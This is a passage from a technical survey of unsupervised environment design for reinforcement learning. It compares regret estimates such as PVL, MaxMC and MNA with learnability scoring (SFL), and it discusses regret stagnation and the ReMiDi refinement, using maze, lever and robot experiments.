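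ACCEL can edit a level before the agent has mastered it. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes PATH, a method in which the designer specifies which edits make a level harder, and training moves to a harder version only once the agent's return passes a threshold. PATH follows these sequences at random early in training, when almost every level has high regret and the scores do little to distinguish levels. Later, it concentrates on the successors of high-regret levels. Liu and Chen report better generalisation than PLR and ACCEL in mazes and on the walker. The method relies on the designer's ordering because it assumes that an agent that has mastered one level can learn the next within a fixed amount of training.

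### Selecting tasks and opponents as well

In ATLAS, the method from *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, each buffer entry pairs a maze with a task, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Many combinations are impossible, for instance because the maze contains no red square. When the sampler chose mazes and tasks independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. Domain randomisation trained mostly on impossible pairs, and its agents solved almost nothing. With Robust PLR and ACCEL, the share of solvable pairs in the buffer eventually approached 100%, and the agents did far better.

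A further experiment built each task only from objects in its maze, which raised the solvable share to 83.4%. Domain randomisation then matched both methods, with a success rate of about 92% on hand-designed tests. Most of the benefit of selection here therefore came from removing impossible pairs, which a better sampler could also do. Similarly, in the 50-wall mazes, selection lost its advantage once random levels were good enough for training.

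MAESTRO, Samvelyan's method for two-player games, pairs levels with opponents. It keeps a population of opponents and a separate buffer of high-regret levels for each. Choosing the opponent and the level separately can miss the hardest combination, because the opponent that is hardest on average may not be the hardest on a particular level, such as one racetrack.

Other recent work applies the same idea to board games and language models. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) keeps a buffer of board positions that a game-playing program handles badly and restarts games from them. The average regret of these positions fell from 0.655 to 0.296 between entering and leaving the buffer in 9×9 Go, and fell less in Othello and Hex. Some of this fall may be regression to the mean, since positions enter the buffer when their estimated regret is unusually high. *Frontier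 Learning* (2026) trains language models on reasoning problems, prioritizes difficulty levels with many problems that the model solves only sometimes, and corrects for staleness.

### Levels the search never reaches

A buffer can hold only levels that the sampler or the edits have produced. If the sampler places at most 25 walls and nothing edits its mazes, the agent never trains on a maze with 40 walls. The buffer may also lack levels that the sampler can produce but rarely does. If one draw in ten million produces a certain kind of trap, a million draws will miss it about 90% of the time.

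Selecting levels only from a buffer weakens any claim of worst-case robustness. The equilibrium theorems for robust PLR and ACCEL assume that the teacher plays the level with the highest regret in all of Θ. If that level never enters the buffer, the teacher isn't playing a best response and the theorems don't apply. The agent may have low regret on every level in the buffer and still fail badly on others. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* acknowledges that its methods depend entirely on the quality of the sampler's levels, and that its theory does not show that training reaches an equilibrium.

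Random sampling can support a weaker claim about how often the agent fails on random levels. Suppose a developer freezes the agent, tests it on a million new random levels and finds no regret above 0.1. The developer can then be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million of the sampler's levels have higher regret. But if the sampler draws uniformly from 10^47 mazes, three in a million is more than 10^41 mazes, so an opponent who chooses the level deliberately could still find a failure.

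Editing levels extends the search, but only through levels that score well enough to stay in the buffer. Suppose an agent has never needed a key. Adding a locked door across the only route makes the maze impossible, so its regret is zero, while adding a key without a door leaves the task unchanged. The agent would learn something only from a maze with both, and a search that makes one edit at a time may discard both intermediate levels.

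This may be why ATLAS worked best with long sequences of edits. It normally made seven to ten edits before scoring a pair, and performance fell by about 40% when it made only one. Edits can also reduce variety. In a small world with lava, most of the top levels in one ACCEL buffer could descend from only ten ancestors. A larger buffer that also took in new random levels was more varied, and the agent trained on it did better in tests.

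Even when the search finds a suitable level, the agent may fail to learn from it. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents with PLR in Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks. In the most complex setting, PLR kept prioritizing levels that the agent rarely solved. The agent's neural network was also deteriorating. Its weights were growing, and its predictions of which situations would turn out well were becoming less accurate.

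Obando-Ceron and colleagues limited the size of the weights and changed how the network predicts returns, without changing the rule for choosing levels. Agents trained with PLR and ACCEL improved, as did those trained with SFL, which favours levels that the agent solves about half the time. A level that keeps a high score for a long time may therefore point to a problem with the network's training, even if the level is learnable.

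## Estimating regret, and the alternative of learnability

In a maze, a solver can find the shortest path and so give the exact regret, but few environments have such a solver. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher et al., 2025) reports experiments in three environments, and only the maze had one. Without a solver, PAIRED trains an antagonist and uses its return in place of the optimal return, while PLR, ACCEL and their successors estimate regret from the agent's own record on a level.

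### Estimates from the agent's own predictions

Besides its policy, an agent in these experiments learns a value function V, which predicts from its observations how much return is still to come. After each step, the agent can compare its old prediction with the reward it received plus its new prediction:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t)

A positive δ_t means that the step went better than predicted. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* used these errors to define positive value loss (PVL), for an episode of T steps:

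PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max( Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k , 0 )

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count. At λ = 1, the inner sum is the return the agent got from step t onwards minus the return it predicted. The maximum then discards every step where the agent did worse than predicted.

PVL is an odd measure of regret because an agent that fails a solvable maze every time, and expects to, has high regret but a PVL of zero. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* calls the estimate highly biased because it compares the agent's returns with predictions for its current policy, which may be far from optimal. PLR's original score, the average absolute error, can instead push training towards policies with highly variable returns.

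The second estimate, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), compares the predictions with the best return the agent has ever had on the level, R_max:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t ( R_max − V(o_t) )

One lucky success is enough to show that a level is solvable, even if the agent later fails. Until then, R_max gives no information about what a better policy could do. The formula also relies on all the reward arriving at the end of the episode. In car racing, where reward arrives throughout the episode, the comparison used only the prediction at the start.

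### What the estimates rank highly

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested in *No Regrets* whether these scores pick out useful levels. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which wheeled robots steer around obstacles using laser range readings. They took the best agent trained by PLR with MaxMC and collected 2,500 random levels on which its success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent on each level again and compared the scores with its success rate p and with the level's learnability, p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time.

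MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered often scored as high as those it was still learning. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the scores are poor because they rely on the value function, which predicts poorly when a robot sees only its surroundings and can't easily tell how hard the rest of the level is.

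A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, supports this explanation. Suppose success pays 1, failure pays 0, there is no discounting, λ is 1, and the agent predicts the same return v throughout an episode. A success beats the prediction by 1 − v and a failure adds nothing, so the expected PVL is p(1 − v). MaxMC is 1 − v once the agent has solved the level, and −v before that. If the predictions are accurate, so that v = p, MaxMC equals the true regret on any level the agent has solved, and PVL equals the learnability. But if the agent can't tell levels apart and predicts 0.7 on all of them, the scores look very different:

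| Level | Success rate p | True regret | 1 − p | Learnability p(1 − p) | PVL, v = 0.7 | MaxMC, v = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Solvable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Solvable | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Solvable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Solvable | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.3 |

PVL now rises with the success rate, so it ranks the solved levels in the reverse of the correct order. MaxMC only distinguishes levels the agent has solved at least once from levels it has never solved.

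The level buffers had much the same problem. Averaged over training, the agent's success rate was about 0.85 on levels in the PLR buffers and at least 0.94 on those in the ACCEL buffers. Average learnability was 0.01 or 0.02, where the maximum is 0.25. Random levels also averaged 0.01 in a run of Rutherford and colleagues' own method, so by this measure the buffers were hardly better than random levels.

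A score based on predictions can wrongly favour hard levels as well as easy ones, depending on how the predictions are wrong. In the largest Kinetix environments, where PLR kept replaying levels that the agent rarely solved, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that PVL stayed high while learnability stayed low.

### Why p(1 − p)

The learnability score comes from *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), which borrows an idea from educational psychology: people learn fastest from tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy for them. Its general form is

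p × (p* − p)

where p* is the success rate of an optimal policy. If an optimal policy always succeeds, this becomes p(1 − p). The second factor is the agent's regret when success pays 1 and failure 0, so learnability is regret multiplied by the chance of success. Regret measures how much the agent could still gain, and the success rate measures how often it gets an example of what to do.

The paper derives the score from two simple models of learning, in which choosing the task with the highest score gives the largest expected improvement at the next step. The derivation does not consider the worst case. The score, p(1 − p), is also the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is.

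### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues turned the score into a training method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL). It alternates between two stages:

1. The current agent plays a large number of random levels, 5,000 by default, several times each if they are short enough. SFL computes p(1 − p) for every level and keeps those with the highest scores.
2. The agent trains for 50 updates on levels drawn from this set, often mixed with new random ones. SFL then discards the set and starts again.

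In JaxNav, SFL selected 100 of the 5,000 levels and trained only on those. Their average success rate was 0.59 and their average learnability was 0.22. They involved a lot of turning round corners, although compared with PLR's levels, their shortest paths were only slightly longer and they had slightly fewer walls. ACCEL's levels had the most walls but needed less complicated steering, so the number of walls would have been a poor guide to difficulty.

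SFL's extra episodes add little time, because the simulator runs thousands of them in parallel and the agent doesn't learn from them. A single-robot run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR and ACCEL and 84 for robust PLR. This depends on a fast simulator; running 5,000 levels on a physical robot before every 50 updates would be infeasible.

Rutherford and colleagues compared SFL with domain randomisation and PLR in four settings, and with ACCEL in three of them. Their main measure, known as CVaR, was each agent's success rate on the few per cent of solvable levels where it did worst.

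- With one robot in JaxNav, all the methods had similar average success over random levels, but SFL did better on the worst ones.
- With four robots, SFL beat every other method, while PLR and ACCEL failed to beat domain randomisation.
- In mazes, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed tests, and SFL was ahead on the worst levels. When the mazes had at most 30 walls instead of 60, its advantage disappeared.
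- In XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with three million sets of rules and goals, SFL beat both PLR and domain randomisation with the same computing time as PLR.

SFL leads in JaxNav even though Rutherford and colleagues gave it only 60 tuning runs, compared with 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL.

The exact shape of the score matters less than excluding levels that the agent always or never solves. A version that gave the same score to every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 did worse than SFL, but beat PLR, ACCEL and domain randomisation in JaxNav and the existing methods in XLand-Minigrid. Moving the score's peak from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 gave the best results in JaxNav, while moving it to 0.99 gave poor ones. A developer could probably get much of the benefit from the exclusion alone.

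### Exact regret compared with its estimates

SFL's success could mean that regret is the wrong target, or only that PVL and MaxMC estimate it badly. To find out, Rutherford and colleagues ran SFL's procedure in single-robot JaxNav with the score 1 − p, sampling only solvable levels, where 1 − p is close to the true regret. This version matched SFL on both the worst levels and the hand-designed ones, which no other method did. So the problem was poor estimation of regret, at least in this environment.

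Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same score did badly because, as the table shows, it gives an unsolvable level the maximum of 1, even though the true regret there is 0. Learnability does not need this restriction because it is 0 on any level the agent never solves.

JaxNav may also suit exact regret unusually well, because it gives robots a small reward for moving towards the goal, so they can learn something even from a level they always fail. In XLand-Minigrid, a score that approximates regret on the levels the agent sometimes solves did clearly worse than learnability, though it had matched learnability in JaxNav. Beukman and colleagues found that when the adversary could also pick T-shaped mazes with a hidden goal, robust PLR with exact regret produced agents that did poorly in ordinary mazes.

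Swapping scores between methods gave further evidence against the regret estimates. PLR and ACCEL improved when learnability replaced MaxMC, and SFL did worse with PVL than with learnability. But SFL still beat PLR and ACCEL when all three used learnability, so its frequent fresh sampling must account for some of its lead.

### What learnability gives up

When the adversary's payoff is regret, the game is zero-sum, because any return the agent gains on a level reduces the adversary's payoff by the same amount. When the payoff is learnability, both can gain at once. If an agent's success rate on a level rises from 0.1 to 0.5, its return rises and so does the adversary's payoff, from 0.09 to 0.25. The minimax theorem therefore no longer applies, and the agent's policy at equilibrium is no longer guaranteed to be a minimax regret policy.

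When the adversary is rewarded for learnability, an equilibrium can leave the agent with the maximum possible regret on a level. Suppose there are two solvable levels, and the agent always solves the first and always fails the second. Both have a learnability of 0, so an adversary that picks the first gains nothing by switching, and the agent can't improve on the first. This is an equilibrium, yet the agent's regret on the second level is 1. An adversary rewarded with true regret would switch to the second level.

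So and colleagues object that SFL ignores hard but feasible conditions in which the agent has not yet succeeded. Learnability also doesn't measure how well the agent succeeds. An agent that always takes 100 steps through a 25-step maze has a success rate of 1 and a learnability of 0, although its regret is 0.27. If a coin toss decides a level's outcome, the level's learnability stays at 0.25 whatever the agent does. Rutherford and colleagues restrict SFL to deterministic levels that end in success or failure, and Monette and colleagues have since extended the score to other returns.

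A defender of learnability can reply that PLR and ACCEL never had the guarantee in practice. It requires an adversary that maximises true regret, but in the table a solvable level that the agent never solves ranks at the bottom under PVL and MaxMC, just as it does under learnability. Some guarantees survive small errors. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves one that weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of the maximum regret. But an adversary that mostly picks levels the agent has mastered falls so far short that little of the guarantee remains.

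The choice should therefore depend on whether regret can be computed exactly. Monette and colleagues tested both scores in a method that adjusts the probability of each stored level by gradient ascent. In mazes, where they had exact regret, their method with that score strongly outperformed every other method, including SFL, on the worst levels. In XLand-Minigrid, where they had to estimate regret with PVL, their method improved on earlier ones only when it used learnability. They suggest that exact regret may produce more robust policies because it keeps the game zero-sum.

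Learnability is also used in environments where nobody can compute regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses it to choose among levels written by a language model for Craftax, a survival game. The success rates used to calculate learnability were informative only if the agent was trying to reach a level's goal, and it often collected easy rewards for food and resources instead. The method therefore gives the agent a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent return in the full game.

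### Better estimates of regret

Other researchers keep regret as the target and try to estimate it better. *TRACED* splits regret into an error in the value function, a difference in immediate reward and a difference in future value, and argues that PVL covers only the first. It trains a second network to predict what the agent will observe next, and adds this network's average error to PVL. It also favours levels that seem to help the agent on other levels, which it measures by how much the estimated regret of other replayed levels falls afterwards.

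After 10,000 updates, *TRACED* agents solved 66% of trials on 12 test mazes, compared with 54% for ACCEL. In separate runs, removing the prediction error lowered the solve rate from 70% to 40%, below ACCEL's 49%. In four-robot JaxNav, *TRACED* did about as well as SFL, though with only three runs and a fifth of the training that Rutherford and colleagues used.

The prediction error probably does not work by measuring regret. The paper proves only that a constant multiple of this error is an upper bound on one part of regret, and regret can be zero even when the bound is high. For example, an agent can make large prediction errors in an unsolvable maze, where regret is zero. The extra term may help simply by directing training towards unfamiliar levels.

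Maximised negative advantage (MNA), from *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, follows more directly from the definition of regret. Suppose an agent starts a maze with an expected return of 0.5. It walks up to the goal, where its expected return is 0.9, then turns away and runs out of time. Ignoring discounting, another policy could make the same moves up to the goal and then expect 0.9, so the best possible return is at least 0.9 and the agent's regret is at least 0.4. With λ = 1, PVL scores this episode 0, because the agent never did better than it predicted.

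In general, if the level is deterministic and V is accurate, then

Regret_θ(π) ≥ max over k of ( r_0 + γ r_1 + … + γ^{k−1} r_{k−1} + γ^k V(s_k) ) − V(s_0)

The term in brackets is the expected return of a policy that copies the agent's first k steps and then continues as the agent normally does. At k = 0 it equals V(s_0), so the bound is never negative.

MNA makes two changes to this bound. Instead of V(s_0), it subtracts the rewards received over the next n steps plus the value predicted at the end of them, so it depends less on the first prediction being right. It also takes the maximum only over those n steps, since a longer search is more likely to include a prediction that is too high. The score averages the result over every starting step in the episode and over different values of n, giving more weight to small ones.

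A level with a walled-off goal can still score highly if the agent wrongly expects to reach it. MNA therefore sets the score to 0 on any level the agent has never solved. This excludes unsolvable levels, but also solvable ones that are still beyond the agent, the same weakness that So and colleagues criticise in learnability. MNA differs from learnability on levels the agent has solved, where it uses the whole episode instead of only the final result.

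### Building the maze as the agent explores

The same paper uses MNA to train a level generator. PAIRED's adversary gets one reward after placing 52 objects, some of which may be in parts of the maze that the agent never visits. Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen) instead starts with an empty level and fills in tiles only when they come into the agent's five-by-five view, before the agent can move.

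This allows the generator to receive rewards throughout the episode. PVL, MaxMC and the average in MNA are all averages of some quantity G_t over the agent's steps, so DEGen can divide the total among the generator's actions:

r = (1/T) Σ G_t, summed over the agent's steps between this action and the next

If the generator places a door and the agent does badly for the next 10 steps, the reward for those steps arrives at once. The levels also vary more, because the agent's random choices affect what the generator has to build.

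Unlike an adversary that fixes the level in advance, a generator of this kind can react to the agent. At a fork, it could put the goal in one arm after the agent enters the other. Randomising between the arms would no longer protect the agent, so DEGen's game is harder for the agent than the one in the original minimax regret theorem.

The experiments used ordinary mazes and mazes with a key and a locked door. The test levels stayed the same while the training mazes grew from 13 by 13 tiles to 21 by 21. The table gives average solve rates over eight runs.

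| Method | No key, 13×13 | Key, 13×13 | Key, 17×17 | Key, 21×21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.76 | 0.52 | – | – |
| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | – | – |
| PLR with PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | – | – |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | – | – |
| PLR with MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | – | – |
| ACCEL with MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| DEGen with MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

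In the key mazes, PLR did far worse than random levels when it used PVL as its score, and far better when it used MNA. Random mazes seldom require the key, so a score that favours levels where the agent does well can easily filter out the few that do.

DEGen's own advantage appears only in the largest mazes. It matched PLR at 17 by 17 tiles, and at 21 by 21 its agents solved nearly twice as many trials. Random sampling rarely produces a large maze in which a door blocks the only route, but a generator can learn to build one. The two larger sizes had half as many training updates as the smallest, so shorter training partly explains why PLR's results fall as the mazes grow. There are no results for SFL at the larger sizes.

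The generator needed both DEGen and MNA. Agents trained with a generator that used MNA but built the whole maze in advance solved only 34% of trials without keys and 8% of trials with them. DEGen with PVL or MaxMC did no better than domain randomisation, and usually did worse. A generator trained to maximise a flawed score can learn to exploit the flaws, while PLR only selects from randomly sampled environments.

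MaxMC can work better than MNA. In a version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, ACCEL solved 51% of trials with MaxMC but only 21% with MNA, while DEGen solved 49% and SFL solved 2%. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the others are hard, so the agent may have solved too few levels for SFL to rank. That can't be the whole explanation, because MNA also gives zero to levels the agent has never solved, yet PLR with MNA solved 36%.

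DEGen took about 26 hours per run in the mazes, compared with 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL. Each method got the same number of agent updates, so the comparisons don't show whether PLR would catch up in large mazes if it trained for as long as DEGen. DEGen also requires knowing which parameters affect what the agent is about to see. This is easy on a grid, but much harder for a robot whose camera image depends on lighting, textures and distant objects.

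## When the largest regret cannot be reduced

Even when regret is computed exactly, the agent may have nothing left to learn from the level where its regret is highest. Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with two T-shaped mazes that form a version of the hidden-goal game. The goal is in the left arm of one maze and the right arm of the other, but the mazes look identical to the agent. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for turning the wrong way.

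As before, the agent minimizes its largest regret by turning each way half the time. Its expected return is then 0 in both mazes, where the best possible is 1, so its regret is 1 in each. If it always turned left, it could have a regret of 2.

The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, which give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the agent's regret in any of them is at most 0.9. An adversary that maximises exact regret therefore chooses only the T-mazes, each half the time, and the agent never learns to solve the ordinary ones.

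The regret of 1 is irreducible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the irreducible regret of a distribution of levels Λ as

min over π of E[ Regret_θ(π) ], with θ drawn from Λ

where π must act in the same way whenever its observations are the same. For an even mixture of the two T-mazes this is 1, but for either maze alone it is 0, because an agent that always turns the right way has no regret there. Irreducible regret therefore comes from combining levels that need different behaviour.

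An agent can sometimes avoid regret even when it cannot tell two levels apart. If two mazes differ only in a distant corner and both need a left turn now, the agent loses nothing by not knowing which one it is in. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) makes this precise for problems with finitely many actions. The agent can avoid regret at a given point exactly when one action is optimal in every situation consistent with its observations.

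### Indifference and missing experience

Beukman and colleagues call the problem regret stagnation and separate it into two faults. The first is in the objective. An agent that guesses in the T-mazes has a largest regret of 1 whether it solves every ordinary maze or never moves in them. Minimax regret ranks these two agents equally, so which one training produces depends on chance and the network's starting weights.

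The second fault is in the training. At equilibrium, the adversary can't gain by changing its distribution of levels, so the agent trains only on levels from that distribution. A tie-breaking rule that favoured the better agent would not help by itself, because the agent would still have no ordinary mazes to learn from. Making the adversary's choices more random, or slowing its learning, would expose the agent to more levels. But Beukman and colleagues argue that training would remain inefficient as long as the adversary's payoff is highest on levels where the agent can't improve.

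The success guarantee of Dennis and colleagues does not rule this out, because it assumes that a single policy succeeds on every solvable level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that does cover partial observability. Suppose the finished agent will meet levels from some distribution, and let

g = (smallest achievable value of the largest regret) − (irreducible regret of that distribution)

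A minimax regret policy then has an expected return within g of the best possible for any policy with the same observations. If the agent encounters the two T-mazes equally often, g is 0 and its policy is optimal. If it encounters only ordinary mazes that a single policy can solve perfectly, g is 1. The return in those mazes never exceeds 0.9, so a bound of 1 guarantees nothing about the policy's return.

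### Playing the game again on the remaining levels

Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to solve the game, fix what the agent has learned, and play again without the levels that the adversary has already used. A trajectory is the agent's history of observations and actions. It is realisable, for a given policy and set of levels, if the policy could produce it on at least one of those levels. The procedure is as follows:

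1. Solve the ordinary minimax regret game. This gives a policy π₁ and an adversary's distribution Λ₁.
2. Remove every level to which Λ₁ gives a positive probability. From now on, the agent must act like π₁ on all trajectories that π₁ could produce on those levels.
3. Solve the refined game. The adversary maximises regret over the remaining levels, and the agent may choose its behaviour only on trajectories that step 2 left free. This gives π₂ and Λ₂.
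4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the latest policy and all the levels removed so far, until every level has appeared in some adversary's distribution.

The final policy is a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy, or BLP policy. In the example, the first round produces an agent that guesses in the T-mazes. The second round removes these mazes, so the adversary must choose ordinary ones. These ordinary mazes look different from the T-mazes, so the agent can learn to solve them.

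Theorem 4.3 covers a single round. The agent's regret on the removed levels stays the same because its behavior there doesn't change. Its largest regret on the remaining levels can't rise, because keeping the old policy is always an option. Theorem 4.4 applies this argument repeatedly to show that every policy in the sequence is still a minimax regret policy for the full set of levels, and that each round preserves what earlier rounds achieved.

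Neither theorem guarantees that regret will fall, because the equilibrium policy of a refined game is the best only among policies that keep the earlier behaviour. Suppose an ordinary maze begins with a junction that looks just like the one in the T-mazes, and a wrong turn there leads into a pit. The agent must keep turning at random at that junction, so it falls in half the time, and no later round can change this.

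### Perfect Bayesian and lexicographic alternatives

A Nash equilibrium does little to constrain how players would act in situations that the equilibrium never reaches. For example, a shop might deter a rival by threatening a price war that would ruin them both. The shop's threat and the rival's decision to stay away can form a Nash equilibrium, even though carrying out the threat would be foolish. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules this out by requiring every player to act optimally at every point in the game, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

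In Beukman and colleagues' example, the unreached situations are ordinary mazes. Their Theorem 4.6 shows that a BLP policy acts consistently with a perfect Bayesian policy on every trajectory it could produce on any level. The Bayesian policy's beliefs on a trajectory come from the first adversary in the sequence to make that trajectory possible. In an ordinary maze, for instance, the agent acts optimally for the mixture of ordinary mazes that Λ₂ plays.

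There may not be a policy that achieves minimax regret after every trajectory, over the levels still possible at that point. Suppose two levels share a first observation, need different first actions, and look different from the second observation onwards. Once the agent knows which level it is in, its policy meets this requirement only if the first action suited that level, and no single policy can do this for both. Measuring regret only from the current point onwards avoids this contradiction but can raise the regret of the whole policy, as it did from 2 to 100 in the betting example.

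Lexicographic minimax regret is another way to break ties. If two policies have the same largest regret, it compares their second-largest regrets, then their third-largest, and so on. BLP is weaker because it can improve behaviour only on levels that the agent can distinguish from those already removed. For example, in a third maze that looks identical to the two T-mazes, the agent might earn 0.5 if it pauses before turning and 0 if it doesn't. Pausing makes no difference in the other two. The third maze doesn't affect the first round, so the policy from that round may or may not pause, and BLP then fixes that behaviour. The lexicographic rule requires the agent to pause. Beukman and colleagues name this stronger rule as a goal for future work.

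### The ReMiDi algorithm

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) turns this procedure into a training method. In theory, it trains a new policy and a new adversary to equilibrium in each round, then combines the policies into one agent. That agent uses the earliest policy that applies to its current trajectory.

The version of ReMiDi that Beukman and colleagues tested simplifies the algorithm in several ways. Its adversaries are level buffers filled by robust PLR. Because it is hard to detect when a round has reached equilibrium, each buffer gets a fixed amount of training, such as 1,000 replays in the mazes. In theory there could be as many rounds as levels, but the experiments used two or four. A single neural network also replaces the separate policies, and ReMiDi updates it only on the parts of a trajectory that the agent can distinguish from levels in earlier buffers. This preserves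 the earlier behaviour only approximately, because changing the network for one situation can alter what it does in another.

To check whether a new level is distinguishable, ReMiDi replays the agent's actions on every level in the earlier buffers and compares the observations. It rejects the new level if its observations match those from any one of the earlier levels throughout the episode. In the mazes, each buffer held 256 levels, so a candidate for the fourth buffer could be compared with up to 768 levels.

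This check works because the test environments are deterministic. For random environments, Beukman and colleagues suggest making the random seed part of the level, but this would change the regret. If a coin toss decides the outcome and the toss is not part of the level, even the optimal policy can't predict it, so an agent that guesses has no regret. Once the seed is part of the level, the optimal policy for that level always guesses correctly, and the agent has regret it can't remove. They also suggest training a model to estimate how likely each trajectory is under the earlier adversaries.

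### Tests with deliberate guessing games

The adversary had access to exact regret in all of these experiments except those in robotics, where Beukman and colleagues had to approximate the best return. The simplest test had six levels, each with one choice between two actions. When every level had its own observation, minimax regret training found the best action in all six.

Beukman and colleagues then arranged the levels in pairs that looked alike but had opposite correct actions. In one pair, the reward on both levels was 1 for the correct action and −1 for the wrong one, which gives an irreducible regret of 1. In each of the other two pairs, the rewards were 0.7 or −0.7 on one level and 0.1 or −0.1 on the other. The best policy for these pairs chooses the correct action for the 0.7 level seven times out of eight, which gives a regret of 0.175 on both levels. Minimax regret training soon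 used only the first pair and never reached the best regret on the others. ReMiDi reached the best regret on all six levels.

In the maze experiment, half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes. Robust PLR did poorly on ordinary mazes because it trained almost entirely on T-mazes. ReMiDi stopped using T-mazes after the first round and solved more of the test mazes.

A second maze experiment replaced the T-mazes with ordinary mazes in which the agent's observations were all zeros. This is a fairer test, because these uninformative levels don't offer a larger reward than the others. Robust PLR again trained almost entirely on the uninformative levels, yet its agents still solved many test mazes with normal observations. ReMiDi did better, but training on the uninformative levels was clearly less damaging than training on the T-mazes had been.

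The lever game has 64 levers, one of which is correct. The agent sees which one in half of the random levels and has to guess in the rest. When the answer is visible, the reward is 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. When it is hidden, the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing therefore has an irreducible regret of about 19.7, while regret with a visible answer can't exceed 2. When the answer was hidden, agents trained with ReMiDi and robust PLR both found the correct lever about one time in 64. When it was visible, the ReMiDi agent always pulled the correct lever, but the robust PLR agent failed because it had almost never trained on such levels.

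This failure doesn't depend on the tenfold reward. If the rewards were equal, the irreducible regret would be about 1.97. An agent that pulled levers at random even when it could see the answer would have the same regret, so it would still satisfy minimax regret.

The robotics experiment used the Brax physics simulator. In some levels, a robot had to walk forward while the environment distorted its actions. In others, it had to guess the sign of one number in its action, with a reward of 10,000 for a correct guess and −10,000 for a wrong one. The table gives the average return over 10 runs for walking without distortion.

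| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Return-minimising adversary | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Both baselines trained mainly on the guessing levels. ReMiDi's robots learned to walk, but the results don't show how well they coped with distorted actions.

These experiments also omit an obvious comparison with domain randomisation. In the maze and lever experiments, half of the random levels were ordinary ones, so an agent trained on random levels would have had plenty of useful practice. The results show that ReMiDi repairs a fault in adversarial training, but not that the repaired method is better than training without an adversary.

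### How often the problem arises

Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their tests to produce irreducible regret, and that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. The standard mazes do have some irreducible regret, because an agent that sees only a small patch has to search for the goal, while the optimal policy goes straight to it. But with the usual reward function and a 250-step limit, a 50-step detour lowers the return by only 0.18 before discounting.

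Their other reason is that existing methods measure regret badly, which makes these methods less likely to fixate on the levels where regret is truly highest. They expect the problem to grow as the estimates improve. However, a poor estimate doesn't always prevent fixation. If an agent has found the goal of a T-maze once and correctly predicts an average return of 0, the maze has a MaxMC score of 1 however long the agent trains, while a maze it has mastered scores close to 0.

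More recent work has not settled on a remedy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025) suggest a refinement like BLP for cases where g is large, but do not develop it. Monette and colleagues (2025) cite regret stagnation as one reason to score levels by learnability instead. Learnability scoring would work for the hidden levers, where a success rate of 1/64 gives a learnability of about 0.015, but not for T-mazes, where guessing keeps learnability at its maximum.

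### Curricula that distort the agent's beliefs

Besides the problem of irreducible regret keeping the agent from useful levels, a related problem affects what the agent learns from the levels it sees. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a self-driving car on roads with occasional black ice, which it can't see in advance. A curriculum that concentrates on difficult roads will include far more ice than real roads have. The car may learn to expect ice everywhere and drive very slowly even in fine weather.

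The effect follows from Bayes' rule. After a trajectory τ, the probability that the agent is on level θ is

P(θ | τ) ∝ P(θ) × P(τ | θ)

Suppose 5% of real roads are icy but 50% of training roads are. Until the car slips, its trajectory τ gives no information about ice, so the car should treat ice as 5% likely. Instead, it learns to drive as if the chance were 50%. If the car could detect ice directly, τ would show whether the road was icy, and changing the distribution of roads P(θ) would do no harm as long as both kinds still appeared in training.

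The simplest correction is to let the adversary control only what the agent can observe, such as the shape of the road, and to sample ice at its real frequency. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It removes the bias, but the car gets little practice on ice.

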